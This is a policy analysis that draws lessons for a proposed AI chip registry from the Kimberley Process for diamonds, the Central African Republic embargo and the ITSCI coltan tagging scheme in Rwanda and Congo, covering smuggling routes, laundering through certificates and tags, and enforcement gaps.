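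Cutting is the simplest way to take a diamond out of the certificate scheme. The Responsible Jewellery Council's *Standards Guidance* (2013) points out that a diamond polished in the country where it was mined never needs a certificate. Elsewhere, a workshop can cut smuggled stones along with certified ones. Cutting removes much of a stone's weight, so it is hard to reconcile a workshop's polished diamonds with the rough ones it took in. A chip registry would have a similar gap if it stopped tracking chips once a builder had put them into servers.

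### The Republic of the Congo and the 99 per cent claim

In 2004, the scheme's second year, participants removed the Republic of the Congo, the smaller neighbour of the Democratic Republic of Congo, because its exports exceeded its production. It could not prove where its gems came from, according to *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme*, an encyclopedia page on doc.surf. The case is the best evidence that the scheme can catch laundering, and it relied on reconciling quantities for a whole country.

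The mismatch did not show who had dug up the extra stones or whether any rebels had profited, but it was enough for expulsion because a country that cannot account for its exports fails the minimum requirements. After the expulsion, the remaining participants could no longer accept the country's rough diamonds. The country later regained its place and appears in the Kimberley Process's *List of Participants* (2024), but its legal trade is now tiny. It issued three export certificates in 2024, compared with 271 from its larger neighbour, according to the Kimberley Process's *Global Summary*.

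The method worked because the Republic of the Congo was an easy case. A country with large, poorly measured diggings could have passed off the same smuggled stones as its own output without showing a surplus. The test is also weaker for a trading hub, whose exports come from imports and old stock. Resellers and cloud companies would pose the same problem in the AI chip trade.

Defenders of the scheme often judge its success more broadly, by the share of diamonds that are conflict-free. South Africa's mining minister, Susan Shabangu, told a Kimberley meeting in June 2013 that 99 per cent of diamonds traded globally were conflict-free, according to SAnews' *Kimberly Process reforms to curb conflict diamond trade* (2013). Others put conflict diamonds at less than 1 per cent of world production. Compared with Smillie's figure of up to 15 per cent in the late 1990s, this looks like a large improvement.

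The scheme accounts for only part of the decline. The civil wars in Sierra Leone and Angola both ended in 2002, before the first Kimberley certificate, and that alone removed much of the supply of conflict diamonds. The figure is an estimate, because nobody can count the stones that smugglers have hidden.

A share of world trade is a poor measure of whether the controls stop forbidden stones. IPIS and the other campaign groups report that the scheme has officially recognised conflict diamonds in only two places, Côte d'Ivoire and the Central African Republic. They say participants stopped only a handful of shipments from the two countries while hundreds of thousands of carats entered the market. India alone imported about 106 million carats in 2025, and 1 per cent of that is more than a million, so the 99 per cent claim could be true even if participants had missed nearly every embargoed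 stone.

The claim also depends on how the scheme defines conflict diamonds. In November 2024 participants lifted the embargo on the Central African Republic, the last one in force. JCK's *Kimberley Process Lifts Embargo on Central African Republic* noted that the scheme then had no diamonds it designated as conflict diamonds. The scheme therefore counted the entire legal trade as conflict-free from the day of that decision.

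A chip registry could produce an equally reassuring figure. Even if a country registered 99 per cent of its AI chips, the unregistered 1 per cent might be enough for a forbidden data centre. Inspectors would learn more from the share of known diversions the registry had caught.

### The definition of a conflict diamond

The founding document defines conflict diamonds as rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance conflict "aimed at undermining legitimate governments", and refers to Security Council resolutions. The definition doesn't cover diamonds that fund a government's own war, or violence by soldiers or police against miners. Russia is the most prominent example of the first exclusion. It mines more carats than any other country, and the state-owned company Alrosa dominates its diamond industry, but Russian stones still qualify for certificates.

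Participants have tried for years to widen the definition of conflict diamonds, but any one of them can block a change. IDEX Online's *WDC Chief* reports that a three-year reform effort ended without agreement in New Delhi in 2019. In 2022 the head of the World Diamond Council, which represents the industry, told delegates in Botswana that another failure was "not an option". In May 2025 the African Diamond Producers Association, which represents 15 member countries, proposed new wording that seemed to have broad support.

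The November 2025 plenary in Dubai ended in deadlock after five days. The Northern Miner's *Kimberley Process stalls again on conflict diamonds* (2025) names Australia, Canada, the European Union, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom as the participants that blocked the African proposal. They wanted a text that addressed Russian diamonds and the war in Ukraine. The World Diamond Council accused a few members of pushing the scheme into matters of national security beyond its authority. The scheme's Civil Society Coalition, which represents campaign groups, said vetoes came from all sides.

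Accounts of the proposal differ. The Northern Miner reports that it would have covered state-sponsored violence and human rights abuses. According to IDEX Online, Western countries wanted to include the state's armed forces, and many African producers resisted because this would politicise the scheme and undermine sovereignty. IDEX Online's account fits better with the complaint of the Western countries that blocked the proposal, which was that it did not go far enough.

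A year later, India chaired the plenary in New Delhi. When it opened on 30 November 2026, the World Diamond Council's new president, Ronnie VanderLinden, asked for "a decision on two words". IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition* reported that the meeting closed on 4 December, again without agreement on the definition. VanderLinden said the council would take the matter to Ghana, the next chair. The Civil Society Coalition complained that participants could not even agree on whether to acknowledge concerns about diamonds and Russia's war.

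Participants did agree on four administrative matters, according to IANS's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026): the secretariat's funding for 2027 to 2029, its 2027 budget, continuity of leadership when there is no vice-chair, and the choice of Armenia as vice-chair for 2027 and chair for 2028.

The consensus rule helped bring mining, trading and buying countries into one scheme, but it has also preserved most of the compromises they made in 2002. IPIS and the other groups recall that the founders meant to improve the scheme step by step. A registry of AI chips would need to change more often than a diamond scheme. Its reporting threshold, such as 16 H100-equivalents, would need revision as chips and training methods improved, and under a consensus rule any member that benefited from the old threshold could block the revision.

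### The G7 ban on Russian diamonds

The G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, acted outside the Kimberley Process when its members banned Russian diamonds after the invasion of Ukraine. In 2024 they extended the ban to Russian stones processed in other countries, starting in March with stones of one carat or more and adding those of half a carat or more in September. The US version applies even after a third country has transformed a Russian stone into a different product, according to a notice on the customs agency's Cargo Systems Messaging Service, and by then a Kimberley certificate would have expired.

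An earlier Kimberley Process paper, which argued for a wider definition, had warned that if the scheme did not judge sources of diamonds, the market would make its own judgements, which might not treat all countries equally. *Without real, transformative change, KP reform cycle risks joining long list*, by the campaign group RELUFA, also blames the G7's independent action on the scheme's refusal to examine the effects of the invasion.

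The ban covers more of the supply chain but requires only modest proof. US importers must certify where their diamonds were mined. JCK reports that they need not submit supporting documents at import, although they should keep records in case customs officers ask for them. European importers of polished stones sign a statement that, to the best of their knowledge and based on the available documents, the diamonds are not Russian, and officials may demand the evidence. An importer who bought from a mixed parcel may have little evidence to offer, which helps to explain why the European Union now requires a list of countries. The rules on processing in third countries do not apply to diamonds below half a carat.

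Even so, the European Union could impose its requirement without Russia's vote because dealers want to sell there. The draft AI treaty's plan to deny chips to states that don't join relies on similar leverage, except that suppliers hold it instead of buyers.

### The case for the scheme

Smillie, a campaigner who worked with the advocacy group Partnership Africa Canada, found the scheme's first six months very uneven but judged that by the middle of 2003 it was working, "perhaps better than imagined". It had introduced government offices, sealed containers and published statistics to a trade that had mostly lacked them. In 2025, participants reported a total of about $25.6 billion of imports and $25.3 billion of exports, a difference of little more than 1 per cent. This suggests that most of the certified trade arrives where the exporters said it would, although errors in opposite directions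 could cancel out in the totals.

The scheme's recent chairs also defend its narrow mandate. Bin Sulayem, in *Indispensable integrity*, argues that participants cannot punish sovereign states because the founding definition of conflict diamonds covers only rebels, and that better technical systems must come before any broader mandate. India's Suchindra Misra, the 2026 chair, told the World Diamond Council that the rules-based scheme has "demonstrably succeeded" in separating conflict diamonds from the legitimate trade (Nkomfe 2026, *Kimberley Process urged to evolve as traceability, consumer expectations rise*). Krawitz doubts that a new definition would change much in practice, because much of the industry already relies on private traceability systems.

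The campaign groups want companies to investigate their own suppliers and submit to independent audits, which the scheme does not require. They also consider peer reviews too shallow and too rare. The monitoring group did finalise six review visit reports in 2026, and participants submitted 54 annual reports for 2025. But a government has a reason to play down any problems, because its certificates lose value if reviewers find them, and the confidentiality rules make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a review was thorough.

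Bin Sulayem's main practical proposal is digital certification. The United Arab Emirates presented a pilot in 2024, with secure certificates that officials can check by scanning a code and that can list several countries of origin. Bin Sulayem also runs the Dubai commodities centre, which has an interest in the emirate's reputation as a trading hub, but the proposal has merit regardless. Digital records would make forgery harder and let analysts look for odd values or routes as shipments move. They would help least at the two ends of the supply chain, where a miner sells an unrecorded stone to a licensed dealer and where a cutter polishes it.

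## The diamond embargo on the Central African Republic

The only serious penalty in the Kimberley Process is exclusion, and participants excluded the Central African Republic, wholly or partly, from 2013 to 2024. Cameroon, which shares a long and largely unpatrolled border with the country, could still issue certificates, and so could both Congos. The embargo is therefore the clearest test of what happens when a tracing regime bars exports from one country but not from its neighbours.

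Crews dig almost all the country's diamonds from small pits with hand tools. USGS's *The Central African Republic Diamond Database* estimates that 60,000 to 90,000 people work as miners. Officials have no single place, such as a factory gate, where they could count the output.

### Eleven years of restrictions

In March 2013 Séléka, a coalition of rebel groups, captured the capital, Bangui, and its leader became president. The Kimberley Process temporarily suspended the country in May, then made the suspension full in June 2014 because shipments had continued to leave. Beevor (2024), in *A Blunt Tool for a Delicate Task*, a study for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, contrasts this with an earlier coup. François Bozizé, another rebel leader whose forces had exploited diamonds, seized power in 2003, and that suspension lasted only two months. Once Bozizé was president,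 his forces no longer counted as rebels under the scheme's definition.

In 2015, Kimberley Process participants agreed on terms for partly lifting the embargo. A district could export again if the government controlled it, rebels did not interfere, people could travel safely and officials could trace the stones, according to IPIS's *Kimberley Process lifts conflict diamonds embargo on the Central African Republic*. Legal exports resumed in 2016, and eight districts in the southwest had qualified by 2019.

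At first, an international monitoring team had to approve each parcel before it left Bangui. Parcels waited one to three months, which tied up money that the buying houses needed for their next purchases. In 2019 participants replaced approval with notification, so exporters could ship the diamonds first and the team would check photographs afterwards for the sizes, colours and clarity typical of southwestern stones. An expert who had worked on the team told Beevor that the photographs were often poor and arrived months late, after the stones had gone to buyers. Smugglers were also suspected of having learned which mixture of stones would pass.

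A review mission led by South Africa visited the Central African Republic in September 2024 and recommended ending the restrictions, according to Business Report's *KPCS lifts diamond trade restrictions on Central African Republic after 11 years* (2024). The Kimberley Process lifted them on 15 November 2024, the last day of its plenary in Dubai (Kimberley Process, 2024; JCK). The only condition was that the government report on its progress at two meetings in 2025. IPIS considers the decision largely political. In the same week, the UN Security Council extended its peacekeeping mission in the country, citing the continued threat from armed groups.

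### Routes through the neighbours

*From Conflict to Illicit* (Obale, 2016), a report for the campaign group Partnership Africa Canada, found that some smuggled diamonds received genuine Cameroonian certificates. It draws on visits to the diamond towns of eastern Cameroon and interviews with more than 40 people, including miners, traders, refugees and officials. Traders declared the smuggled stones to be Cameroonian, as *Cameroon involved in Central African ‘conflict diamonds’ trade* also reports. Officials recorded where a buying house had bought a diamond, not where it was mined, so a stone from across the border was recorded as local production at its first recorded sale. According to Obale, some of the officials responsible for the certificates helped the smugglers.

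This route cannot have carried much of the trade. Cameroon's official production averaged 3,000 carats a year between 2013 and 2016. Even if all of this had been smuggled in, it would have equalled less than 1 per cent of the Central African Republic's exports in 2012. Far more stones crossed Cameroon undeclared. Obale attributes this mainly to Cameroon's 24.5 per cent export tax, about eight times the rate in most other African countries, which made it cheaper to obtain papers elsewhere.

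As a result, Cameroon never showed a surplus like the one that exposed the Republic of the Congo in 2004. AI chips could also pass through a transit state without entering its records. In a chip registry, however, the exporter would already have recorded the chip and its intended buyer, so the entry would remain open if the buyer never confirmed delivery.

The best-documented parcel went through the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Dubai. The Citizen's *Following the blood diamond trail from CAR to Cameroon* dates its seizure by Belgian authorities in Antwerp to August 2014. Its Kimberley certificate listed the Democratic Republic of the Congo as the origin. Beevor reports that Belgian and UN investigators traced the stones to rebel-held mines in the Central African Republic, and believed that associates of Badica, one of the country's main buying houses, had bought them there. The UN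 imposed sanctions on Badica and its Antwerp sister company, Kardiam, in 2015 and lifted them in 2021. Badica considered the sanctions unfair. Former UN investigators told Beevor that other companies had also bought from armed groups, but that there was enough evidence only against Badica.

According to Beevor, Dubai was the hub smugglers used most to hide stones in parcels of mixed origin, and they usually had the stones cut in India. The partial reopening also made it possible for buyers inside the Central African Republic to mix eastern stones with southwestern ones before local officials sealed the bag.

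Some smugglers bypassed neighbouring countries. In a case that emerged in 2021, a network that included Portuguese UN peacekeepers carried diamonds, gold and drugs from Bangui to Lisbon on military aircraft that nobody searched.

### Exports, smuggled volume and seizures

The official export figures for most of the period come from *Résultats de l'étude diagnostique sur la contrebande des diamants en République Centrafricaine* (2021) by Brosseni Yali, who was the country's permanent secretary for the Kimberley Process. The 2022 figure comes from Beevor.

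| Year | Legal exports (carats) | Share of 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 365,917 | 100% |
| 2013 (first quarter) | 125,872 | 34% |
| 2014 and 2015 | 0 | 0% |
| 2016 | 12,641 | 3% |
| 2017 | 59,408 | 16% |
| 2018 | 11,526 | 3% |
| 2019 (to October) | 18,171 | 5% |
| 2021 (to December) | about 102,000 | 28% |
| 2022 | 118,044 | 32% |

The 2017 peak may consist largely of old stock. Rough & Polished's *Failed embargo, new crises* (2025) attributes a brief rise to the buying house Sodiam, which exported more than 66,000 carats from its stockpile and then closed, although the article dates the sale to 2018, not 2017.

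Researchers estimate smuggling by subtracting legal exports from estimated production. Verbruggen (2021), in *Illicit diamond flows from the Central African Republic*, used this method for 2016 to 2020:

| Period | Produced per year | Legally exported per year | Smuggled per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2018 | 359,000 | 30,000 | 329,000 |
| 2019–2020 | 200,000 | 35,000 | 165,000 |

Three years at the higher rate and two at the lower add up to about 1,317,000 carats. Verbruggen gives the total as 1,217,000, apparently because of an addition error, and values it at $183 million to $243 million by assuming $150 to $200 a carat. At those prices, the corrected total would be worth $198 million to $263 million. The price is uncertain because smugglers probably prefer more valuable stones, but embargoed diamonds also sold at a discount.

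The production figures are the weakest part of the estimate. The 359,000 carats are the midpoint of a UN range of 267,000 to 451,000 for 2017. The US Geological Survey estimated 330,000 for the same year from satellite images. A field survey in 2019 produced a figure of only 187,000 by extrapolating from mines in the west to the whole country. Part of the apparent halving of smuggling after 2018 could therefore come from the change in method.

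Verbruggen also ignored stocks, reasoning that traders need cash quickly. Some buying houses held stocks during the embargo, as Agger noted in *Warlord Business* (2015), a report for the Enough Project, a campaign group. But Sodiam's stock of 66,000 carats equals only about 5 per cent of the smuggled total, so this omission probably matters less than the uncertainty about production.

Even with these errors, the illicit share clearly grew. Verbruggen's figures imply that smugglers took 92 per cent of production in 2016 to 2018 and 83 per cent in the next two years. Estimates for the years before 2013 range from less than 10 per cent to 40 per cent.

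Much of this smuggling involved stones that dealers could have exported legally. The southwestern districts open for export produced about 164,000 carats in 2017, according to a LandLinks summary of a study by the country's mining ministry and a US-funded project. Legal exports in 2018 amounted to only 7 per cent of that. Dealers in those districts evidently had reasons to smuggle other than the ban, such as taxes, delays and the low risk of punishment.

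Seizures were rare. Campaign groups count only a handful, including the Antwerp parcel, for this embargo and the one on Côte d'Ivoire combined. Obale also cites a forged Cameroonian certificate for 4,523 carats, intercepted in 2016, as a sign of the scale of the smuggling, because the quantity exceeded Cameroon's annual production. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because Van Bockstael found that swindlers used most forged certificates to sell diamonds that did not exist.

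The mining ministry's study found no smuggler who had faced consequences in recent years. Before the crisis, officers at Bangui airport made some arrests, partly because they received a financial reward for seizures. According to the study, enforcement would be futile unless governments decided what to do with confiscated diamonds.

### Smuggling networks, gold and the people who gained

Beevor held 14 long remote interviews with former UN officials and investigators, mining experts, journalists, campaigners and business representatives, and reviewed published research. IPIS's *Diamonds, conflict and crime in the Central African Republic*, published in June 2025, also draws on interviews with miners, traders and officials from the country. The two studies agree on most points but are not fully independent. Beevor's estimate of the value of smuggled diamonds closely matches that of Verbruggen,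 who worked for IPIS. IPIS also belongs to the coalition of campaign groups that has long criticised the Kimberley Process.

Beevor attributes the stronger smuggling networks to a disruption in how miners finance their work. A crew may dig for months without finding a diamond, so a financier buys its food and tools in return for a share of any stones. Many of these financiers were Muslim traders who fled to Cameroon when militias attacked them. The embargo then reduced the legal demand and capital that the remaining financiers relied on. Smugglers did not fund the digging, so they could offer miners more for their stones than the financiers did. Some miners concluded that the financiers had been fixing prices, and relationships between the two groups did not easily recover when legal exports resumed.

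Sellers could also use a small legal business to hide a larger illegal one. A former UN investigator told Beevor that most illicit sellers took 10 to 20 per cent of their stones to the official office and sold the rest across the border. According to Rough & Polished, the country had about 250 licensed traders in 2023, but most recorded very few transactions. An AI chip reseller could similarly register some sales correctly and leave others out.

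Miners also moved into gold, which was free of sanctions, easier to finance and usable as money in a village shop. Miners produced five times as many carats of gold as of diamonds in the first quarter of 2023, according to one of Beevor's interviewees. The embargo was only one cause of the shift to gold. Another was a sharp rise in the gold price in 2020. Armed groups followed the miners and taxed gold too.

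Smugglers with connections on both sides of the border benefited most. IPIS found that Lebanese networks expanded and that politicians in Cameroon and the Central African Republic profited from protecting the trade. Wagner, the Russian mercenary group that arrived to support the government, also acquired mining and trading interests. The state lost most of its diamond revenue, and miners received lower prices because both legal and illegal traders discounted for the risk.

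### Whether the country would have been better off without an embargo

The evidence that the embargo increased smuggling is fairly strong. It is harder to show that the embargo did more harm than good overall, because the war, which had begun shortly before, also drove away financiers, closed roads and weakened the state.

In 2019 the monitoring team stopped approving parcels in advance, and exports rose roughly fivefold over the next two years. This suggests that the approval delays had been pushing lawful stones into the illegal trade. But a new buying house had also opened, and Brosseni Yali credits government reforms. The weaker checks may also have let more eastern stones into the legal exports, in which case part of the recovery came from laundered stones.

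The best argument for the embargo is that, in its first months, it kept the rebel Séléka government from openly taxing legal exports, which had been worth $50 million to $60 million a year. In 2015, under the full embargo, Agger estimated that armed groups earned $3.87 million to $5.8 million a year from diamonds. Nobody knows what they would have earned without the embargo, and even this amount could pay for widespread fighting in such a poor country.

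The embargo's later benefit is less clear. IPIS accepts that diamonds came to finance less of the conflict, but attributes this mainly to the move into gold and a Wagner-backed offensive in 2021. Armed groups also had other income. One mining expert told Beevor that they charged everyone at their roadblocks, whether the traveller was carrying "gold or diamonds or bananas". In the eastern town of Sam Ouandja, mining increased after the ban as armed groups tried to raise more money.

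The embargo reassured diamond buyers but did little to protect them, because smuggled stones still reached Dubai, Antwerp and India. Most buyers faced a small risk anyway, since Verbruggen's highest annual estimate, 329,000 carats, is about 0.3 per cent of the volume India imported in 2025. On balance, the initial suspension was defensible, but the case for keeping it for 11 years without effective controls in Cameroon is weak.

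### Ghana and the embargo on Côte d'Ivoire

Kimberley Process participants had been firmer with Ghana, a neighbour of Côte d'Ivoire, during the embargo that the UN imposed on Ivorian diamonds in 2005. In 2006 a UN report found that Ghana had been certifying Ivorian conflict diamonds. The Kimberley Process gave Ghana three months to tighten its controls and allowed it to export diamonds during that time only under the supervision of outside experts. Review teams then returned to check on its progress.

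Obale recommended the same treatment for Cameroon in 2016, when the country had still not introduced the extra checks that participants had requested in 2013. Participants approved a programme of regional cooperation in 2017 (IPIS, *Concept Note on the High Level Workshop on Diamond Fraud and Smuggling*, 2021), and six countries launched it in April 2019. They agreed to hold a joint training meeting for police and customs officers within six months. The pandemic delayed the meeting until December 2021 (Thierens and Verbruggen, *Atelier de haut niveau sur la lutte contre la fraude*, 2022).

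The threat of lost exports would probably have worked less well on Cameroon than on Ghana, which had a substantial diamond trade to protect. Cameroon had only about 3,000 carats a year, and most smugglers passing through it did not use its certificates. Suppliers of AI chips could face the same problem. They can put pressure on a transit state that wants many chips for its own data centres, but a state that only hosts resellers has much less to lose.

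## Numbered tags on Rwandan and Congolese minerals

Rwanda has had far more to gain from smuggled minerals than Cameroon had from smuggled diamonds, and its own officials attach the tags that should keep those minerals out of its exports. The tags belong to ITSCI, a scheme that tin and tantalum companies launched around 2010 for the ores of tin, tantalum and tungsten (3T minerals). The scheme has failed worst at keeping out smuggled coltan, the ore of tantalum, a metal that manufacturers use in small components for phones, cars and computers.

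ITSCI numbers every bag of ore, whereas the Kimberley Process numbers only the certificate for a shipment. In that respect ITSCI is the more useful comparison for a chip registry.

### From the mine to the exporter

At the mine, a government agent weighs each bag, closes it with a numbered tag and logs the number, weight, date and mine. Traders and processors later open the bags to clean and combine the ore. An agent then tags the new bags and logs which mine tags they replace, so a buyer abroad can trace a shipment to a group of mines. In Rwanda the agents work for the Rwanda Mines, Petroleum and Gas Board, which also regulates the industry. Rwandan law requires exporters to have their minerals traced, so ore without tags cannot legally leave the country.

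Two industry associations oversee ITSCI, and companies in the trade pay for it, largely through a levy on the minerals they export. The scheme therefore loses income when it suspends a large exporter. The campaign group Global Witness considers this a conflict of interest and wants outsiders to share in running the scheme.

Smugglers can defeat the tags without forging any. Suppose a small Rwandan mine produces 600 kilograms of coltan a month but reports 1,000. It receives tags for twenty 50-kilogram bags and fills only twelve, so a trader can put the other eight tags on bags of smuggled ore. An auditor who compares bags with records at any later stage will find genuine tags, no repeated numbers and matching weights. The only false entry is the mine's output, and somebody has to measure what the mine produces to expose it.

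The forged university order in the chip 7302 example would affect a chip registry in the same way, because it would put a false entry under a genuine number.

### Coltan from Rubaya

The mines around Rubaya, in the Congolese province of North Kivu, supply about 15 per cent of the world's tantalum. ITSCI stopped tagging there in December 2023, after armed groups had repeatedly entered the mines. M23, a rebel group backed by Rwanda's army, seized the main roads late that year and had captured the mines by April 2024. From then on, buyers who insisted on ITSCI tags could get Rubaya's coltan only if its origin was falsified.

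The UN Group of Experts, which investigates sanctions violations in the Democratic Republic of the Congo for the Security Council, estimated that smugglers took more than 120 tonnes of coltan a month to Rwanda between May and October 2024, according to Global Witness' *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (2026). Panzi Foundation's *Statement following the publication of the 27 December 2024 letter* instead describes this as the amount whose trade and transport M23 controlled. Reuters' *Congo rebels muddy minerals market with illegal Rwanda exports, says UN report* (2025) gives a much lower figure from the same experts, at least 150 tonnes for the whole of 2024. The figures probably differ because the lower one is the minimum the experts could document and the higher one estimates the total flow.

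M23 earned at least $800,000 a month by taxing the production and trade of this coltan, according to the experts. Traders told Global Witness that they paid M23 $4 a kilogram, which would come to $480,000 on 120 tonnes before any tax on production. M23's fighters also checked traders' tax receipts against their goods at roadblocks and at the border, more consistently than many officials checked paperwork in the lawful trade.

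Smuggling grew again after M23 captured Goma, a city on the Rwandan border, in January 2025. That July, the experts reported that it had reached "unprecedented levels" and that traders mixed the looted minerals with Rwandan ore, according to Engineering News' *Mineral smuggling from Congo to Rwanda at 'unprecedented levels', UN says*. Miningmx's *UN names Rwandan firm in Congo mineral trafficking* reports that 195 tons of minerals crossed the border in the last week of March, often at night. That week may not have been typical, because M23 had looted hundreds of tonnes of ore from warehouses in South Kivu in February.

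The UN Group of Experts on the DRC estimated in its *Midterm report of the Group of Experts* (2025) that M23 had also gained control of nearly half of South Kivu's coltan and tin ore production. M23's leaders had barred the Group from Goma and other captured territory since January 2025, so the experts relied on witnesses, documents and satellite images.

The next full report from the UN Group of Experts on the DRC was *5 June 2026 letter from the Group of Experts* (2026), and ITSCI replied to it the following month. In that reply, *3T mineral flows from the Great Lakes Region* (2026), ITSCI says the experts reported that Rwanda's tin ore exports rose by 58 per cent in 2025, from 4,859 to 7,700 tonnes. ITSCI did not dispute that smuggling into Rwanda had increased that year, and said its own risk information also pointed to an increase. The UN Security Council has asked the experts for another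 report by 30 December 2026.

### Traders' accounts of the tags

Global Witness spent a year investigating who bought the smuggled coltan. It interviewed more than 70 people in governments, business, civil society and universities, including traders who admitted to smuggling. It combined customs records from several sources, standardised the companies' names and removed duplicate entries. From January 2023 to September 2025, seven companies exported almost 85 per cent of Rwanda's coltan. Global Witness concluded that at least five of them had bought ore from Rubaya.

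The evidence against the five is uneven:

| Exporter | Evidence of buying from Rubaya | Response |
|---|---|---|
| African Panther Resources | Five traders | Denied an earlier allegation |
| Kanzamin | Four traders and an employee | No reply |
| Philbert Trading Minerals | Two traders | No reply |
| Boss Mining Solution | One trader and the UN experts | Owner denied it to Reuters |
| Sunrise Metal Company | Offered to buy from a researcher posing as a Rubaya trader | No reply |

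Sunrise's offer shows that it was willing to buy smuggled ore, but the offer is weaker evidence than a completed sale. Global Witness counts Sunrise among the companies with "direct evidence" against them, but elsewhere in the same investigation says only that it suspects Sunrise bought conflict minerals.

Four traders said that the coltan they smuggled to ITSCI members received ITSCI tags. One said the exporting company in Kigali, Rwanda's capital, put the tags on. In at least two cases, buyers attached the tags, although officials are supposed to do this. Another smuggler said he could call the Rwandan mining authorities and they would bring as many tags as he needed. In a fourth account, the bags were tagged earlier, in the Congolese border town of Kibumba, so that they already looked lawful on the road to Kigali.

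These accounts are anonymous, and nobody outside Global Witness can test them. They are more credible because the traders were admitting to crimes and several independently described the same practice. But the traders could not say how much coltan was laundered in total, so the claim that smugglers launder "a large share" of their coltan through ITSCI rests mainly on trade figures. Rwanda's official coltan exports rose from 1,046 tonnes in 2021 to 2,743 tonnes in 2025, and Global Witness doubts that Rwandan mines could have produced the increase.

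In an earlier report, *The ITSCI Laundromat* (2022), Global Witness accused major Rwandan exporters of using ITSCI from its first years to launder Congolese minerals. It also described laundering inside Congo, where traders brought ore from areas with armed groups into ITSCI's supply chains. ITSCI denied that anyone had laundered massive volumes through its scheme.

### ITSCI's defence

ITSCI told Global Witness that its system was active and functioning. It pointed to its published incident reports, its suspensions of exporters and its letters warning members of high risks and asking how they were checking their suppliers. It said it had also collected extra data at mines to test whether their reported output was plausible, raised concerns directly with exporters and run training courses. In early 2026 it was reviewing three more exporters. It disputed that it was the dominant scheme, at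 least for 2025.

ITSCI also questioned the UN's estimate that 120 tonnes a month were smuggled into Rwanda. At that rate, smugglers would have brought in about 960 tonnes between May and December 2024, but the tantalum ore ITSCI tagged in Rwanda rose by only about 300 tonnes from the previous year. Global Witness replied that smuggling was already heavy before M23 took the mines, so some of the new smuggled ore could have replaced older smuggled ore. Official figures fit this explanation. Exports grew by about 770 tonnes in 2023, before M23 controlled Rubaya, and by only about 310 tonnes in 2024.

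Some coltan may also have left Rwanda without appearing in its records. Other countries reported importing more than 2,900 tonnes of Rwandan coltan in 2024, at least 500 tonnes more than Rwanda reported exporting. China's imports alone rose by 715 tonnes. These import figures are only suggestive, because traders ship some coltan through Malaysia, so two countries could have counted the same ore. ITSCI's comparison does not refute the UN estimate, though that estimate remains uncertain.

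ITSCI's best argument concerns 2025. The table compares its records with the official coltan figures that Global Witness cites from Rwanda's central bank:

| Year | Official exports (tonnes) | Recorded by ITSCI (tonnes) | ITSCI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,070 | 2,021 | 98% |
| 2024 | 2,384 | 2,354 | 99% |
| 2025 | 2,743 | about 2,030 | 74% |

Official exports rose in 2025, by 212 tonnes according to ITSCI or 359 going by the central bank figures in the table, while the tonnage with ITSCI tags fell by 316. For all 3T minerals together, ITSCI's share of official exports dropped from about three-quarters to a half. ITSCI's figures support its conclusion that the growth in 2025 did not pass through its supply chains, but they do not show that the roughly 2,000 tonnes it still recorded were all Rwandan. The same reasoning counts against ITSCI for 2024, because it implies that year's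 growth did pass through its supply chains. Almost all official exports then had ITSCI tags, and the tagged tonnage grew by slightly more than the official total.

### Mine output, ore grade and geochemical fingerprints

Better tags would not have exposed the false origins. Inspectors needed to measure either the mines' output or the ore itself.

Inspectors could use quantity reconciliation to spot surplus ore if they had reliable output figures for each mine, but Rwanda does not publish figures for individual mines. Rwanda's development board has claimed that the country produces 8,000 to 9,000 tonnes of 3T minerals a year, but the UN experts found that national statistics, geological studies and ITSCI's own records contradict this. Official exports reached 13,295 tonnes in 2025, well above even the board's claim. Old stocks or lawful imports could explain part of the excess, but outsiders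 cannot tell how much without figures for each mine.

ITSCI collects such data but refused to share it with Global Witness, citing confidentiality. When Global Witness pointed out that coltan's share of the tagged minerals had grown from 21 per cent in 2020 to 31 per cent in 2024, ITSCI answered that national totals offer limited insight and that checks on a single mine or transaction work better. ITSCI is right about this, which is a good reason to publish the detailed figures.

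ITSCI's own checks did find suspicious quantities, but penalties were sometimes late or missing. In 2025 it reported 70 incidents involving implausible production or misuse of tags. In one earlier case, inspectors found implausible amounts of ore in a depot belonging to one of Kanzamin's suppliers. ITSCI gave one of the Kanzamin incidents its highest rating, which requires immediate attention and may require buyers to withdraw. Kanzamin stopped exporting at the end of 2024, but ITSCI did not suspend it, and it resumed exports in July 2025. ITSCI also admitted the exporter Space Mining in 2024, after finding that the estimated supply from three of its four suppliers was well above their recorded production.

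Output checks also fail when nobody sees all of a mine's sales. A mine that can produce 10 tonnes a month could sell 8 tonnes to each of two exporters, and each purchase would look plausible on its own. Smelter auditors have the same problem because they usually do not know how much ore other smelters bought from the same mine.

Ore grade, the proportion of metal in the ore, can give a quicker warning. Exporters usually have a laboratory measure it before shipping, since the price depends on it. Global Witness saw one analysis by Alex Stewart International of a sample with more than 41 per cent tantalum, much more than Rwandan coltan typically contains. The company said it could not comment. A single sample does not show how much ore is smuggled, and exporters can hide a high grade by blending. If Rwandan ore contained 25 per cent tantalum, a mixture of three parts of it and one part of the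 41 per cent ore would contain 29 per cent, which might not attract attention.

The chemical composition of ore is harder to fake than a numbered tag. German government scientists developed the analytical fingerprint, a method that compares the composition of an ore sample with that of reference samples from known mines. Coltan deposits differ in their minor elements, so a laboratory can test whether a bag could have come from the mine named on its tag. The method needs good reference samples and works best before traders have mixed ore from many places.

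Rwanda has repeatedly refused to apply the fingerprint, according to a natural resources expert whom Global Witness interviewed, and has questioned its reliability. Global Witness considers it highly precise and reports that it cost millions of dollars to develop but has never served its intended purpose. Rwanda's objection is weaker because buyers rely on similar tests. The trading company Halcyon cited "geo-fingerprinting" when it denied buying Rubaya coltan in 2023. Another trader, Traxys, defended its Rwandan purchases partly by saying that their mineral composition differed from that of Congolese ore. Independent testing could have confirmed or refuted both companies' claims.

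The closest equivalent for an AI chip is the built-in secret key described in some registry proposals, but inspectors would still need the cooperation of whoever held the chip.

### Suspended exporters and a rival scheme

From 2024 to early 2026, ITSCI suspended or expelled six coltan exporters. It later reinstated two of them, one after only a few days and the other, African Panther Resources, after three months. Global Witness asked why African Panther was reinstated and received no answer.

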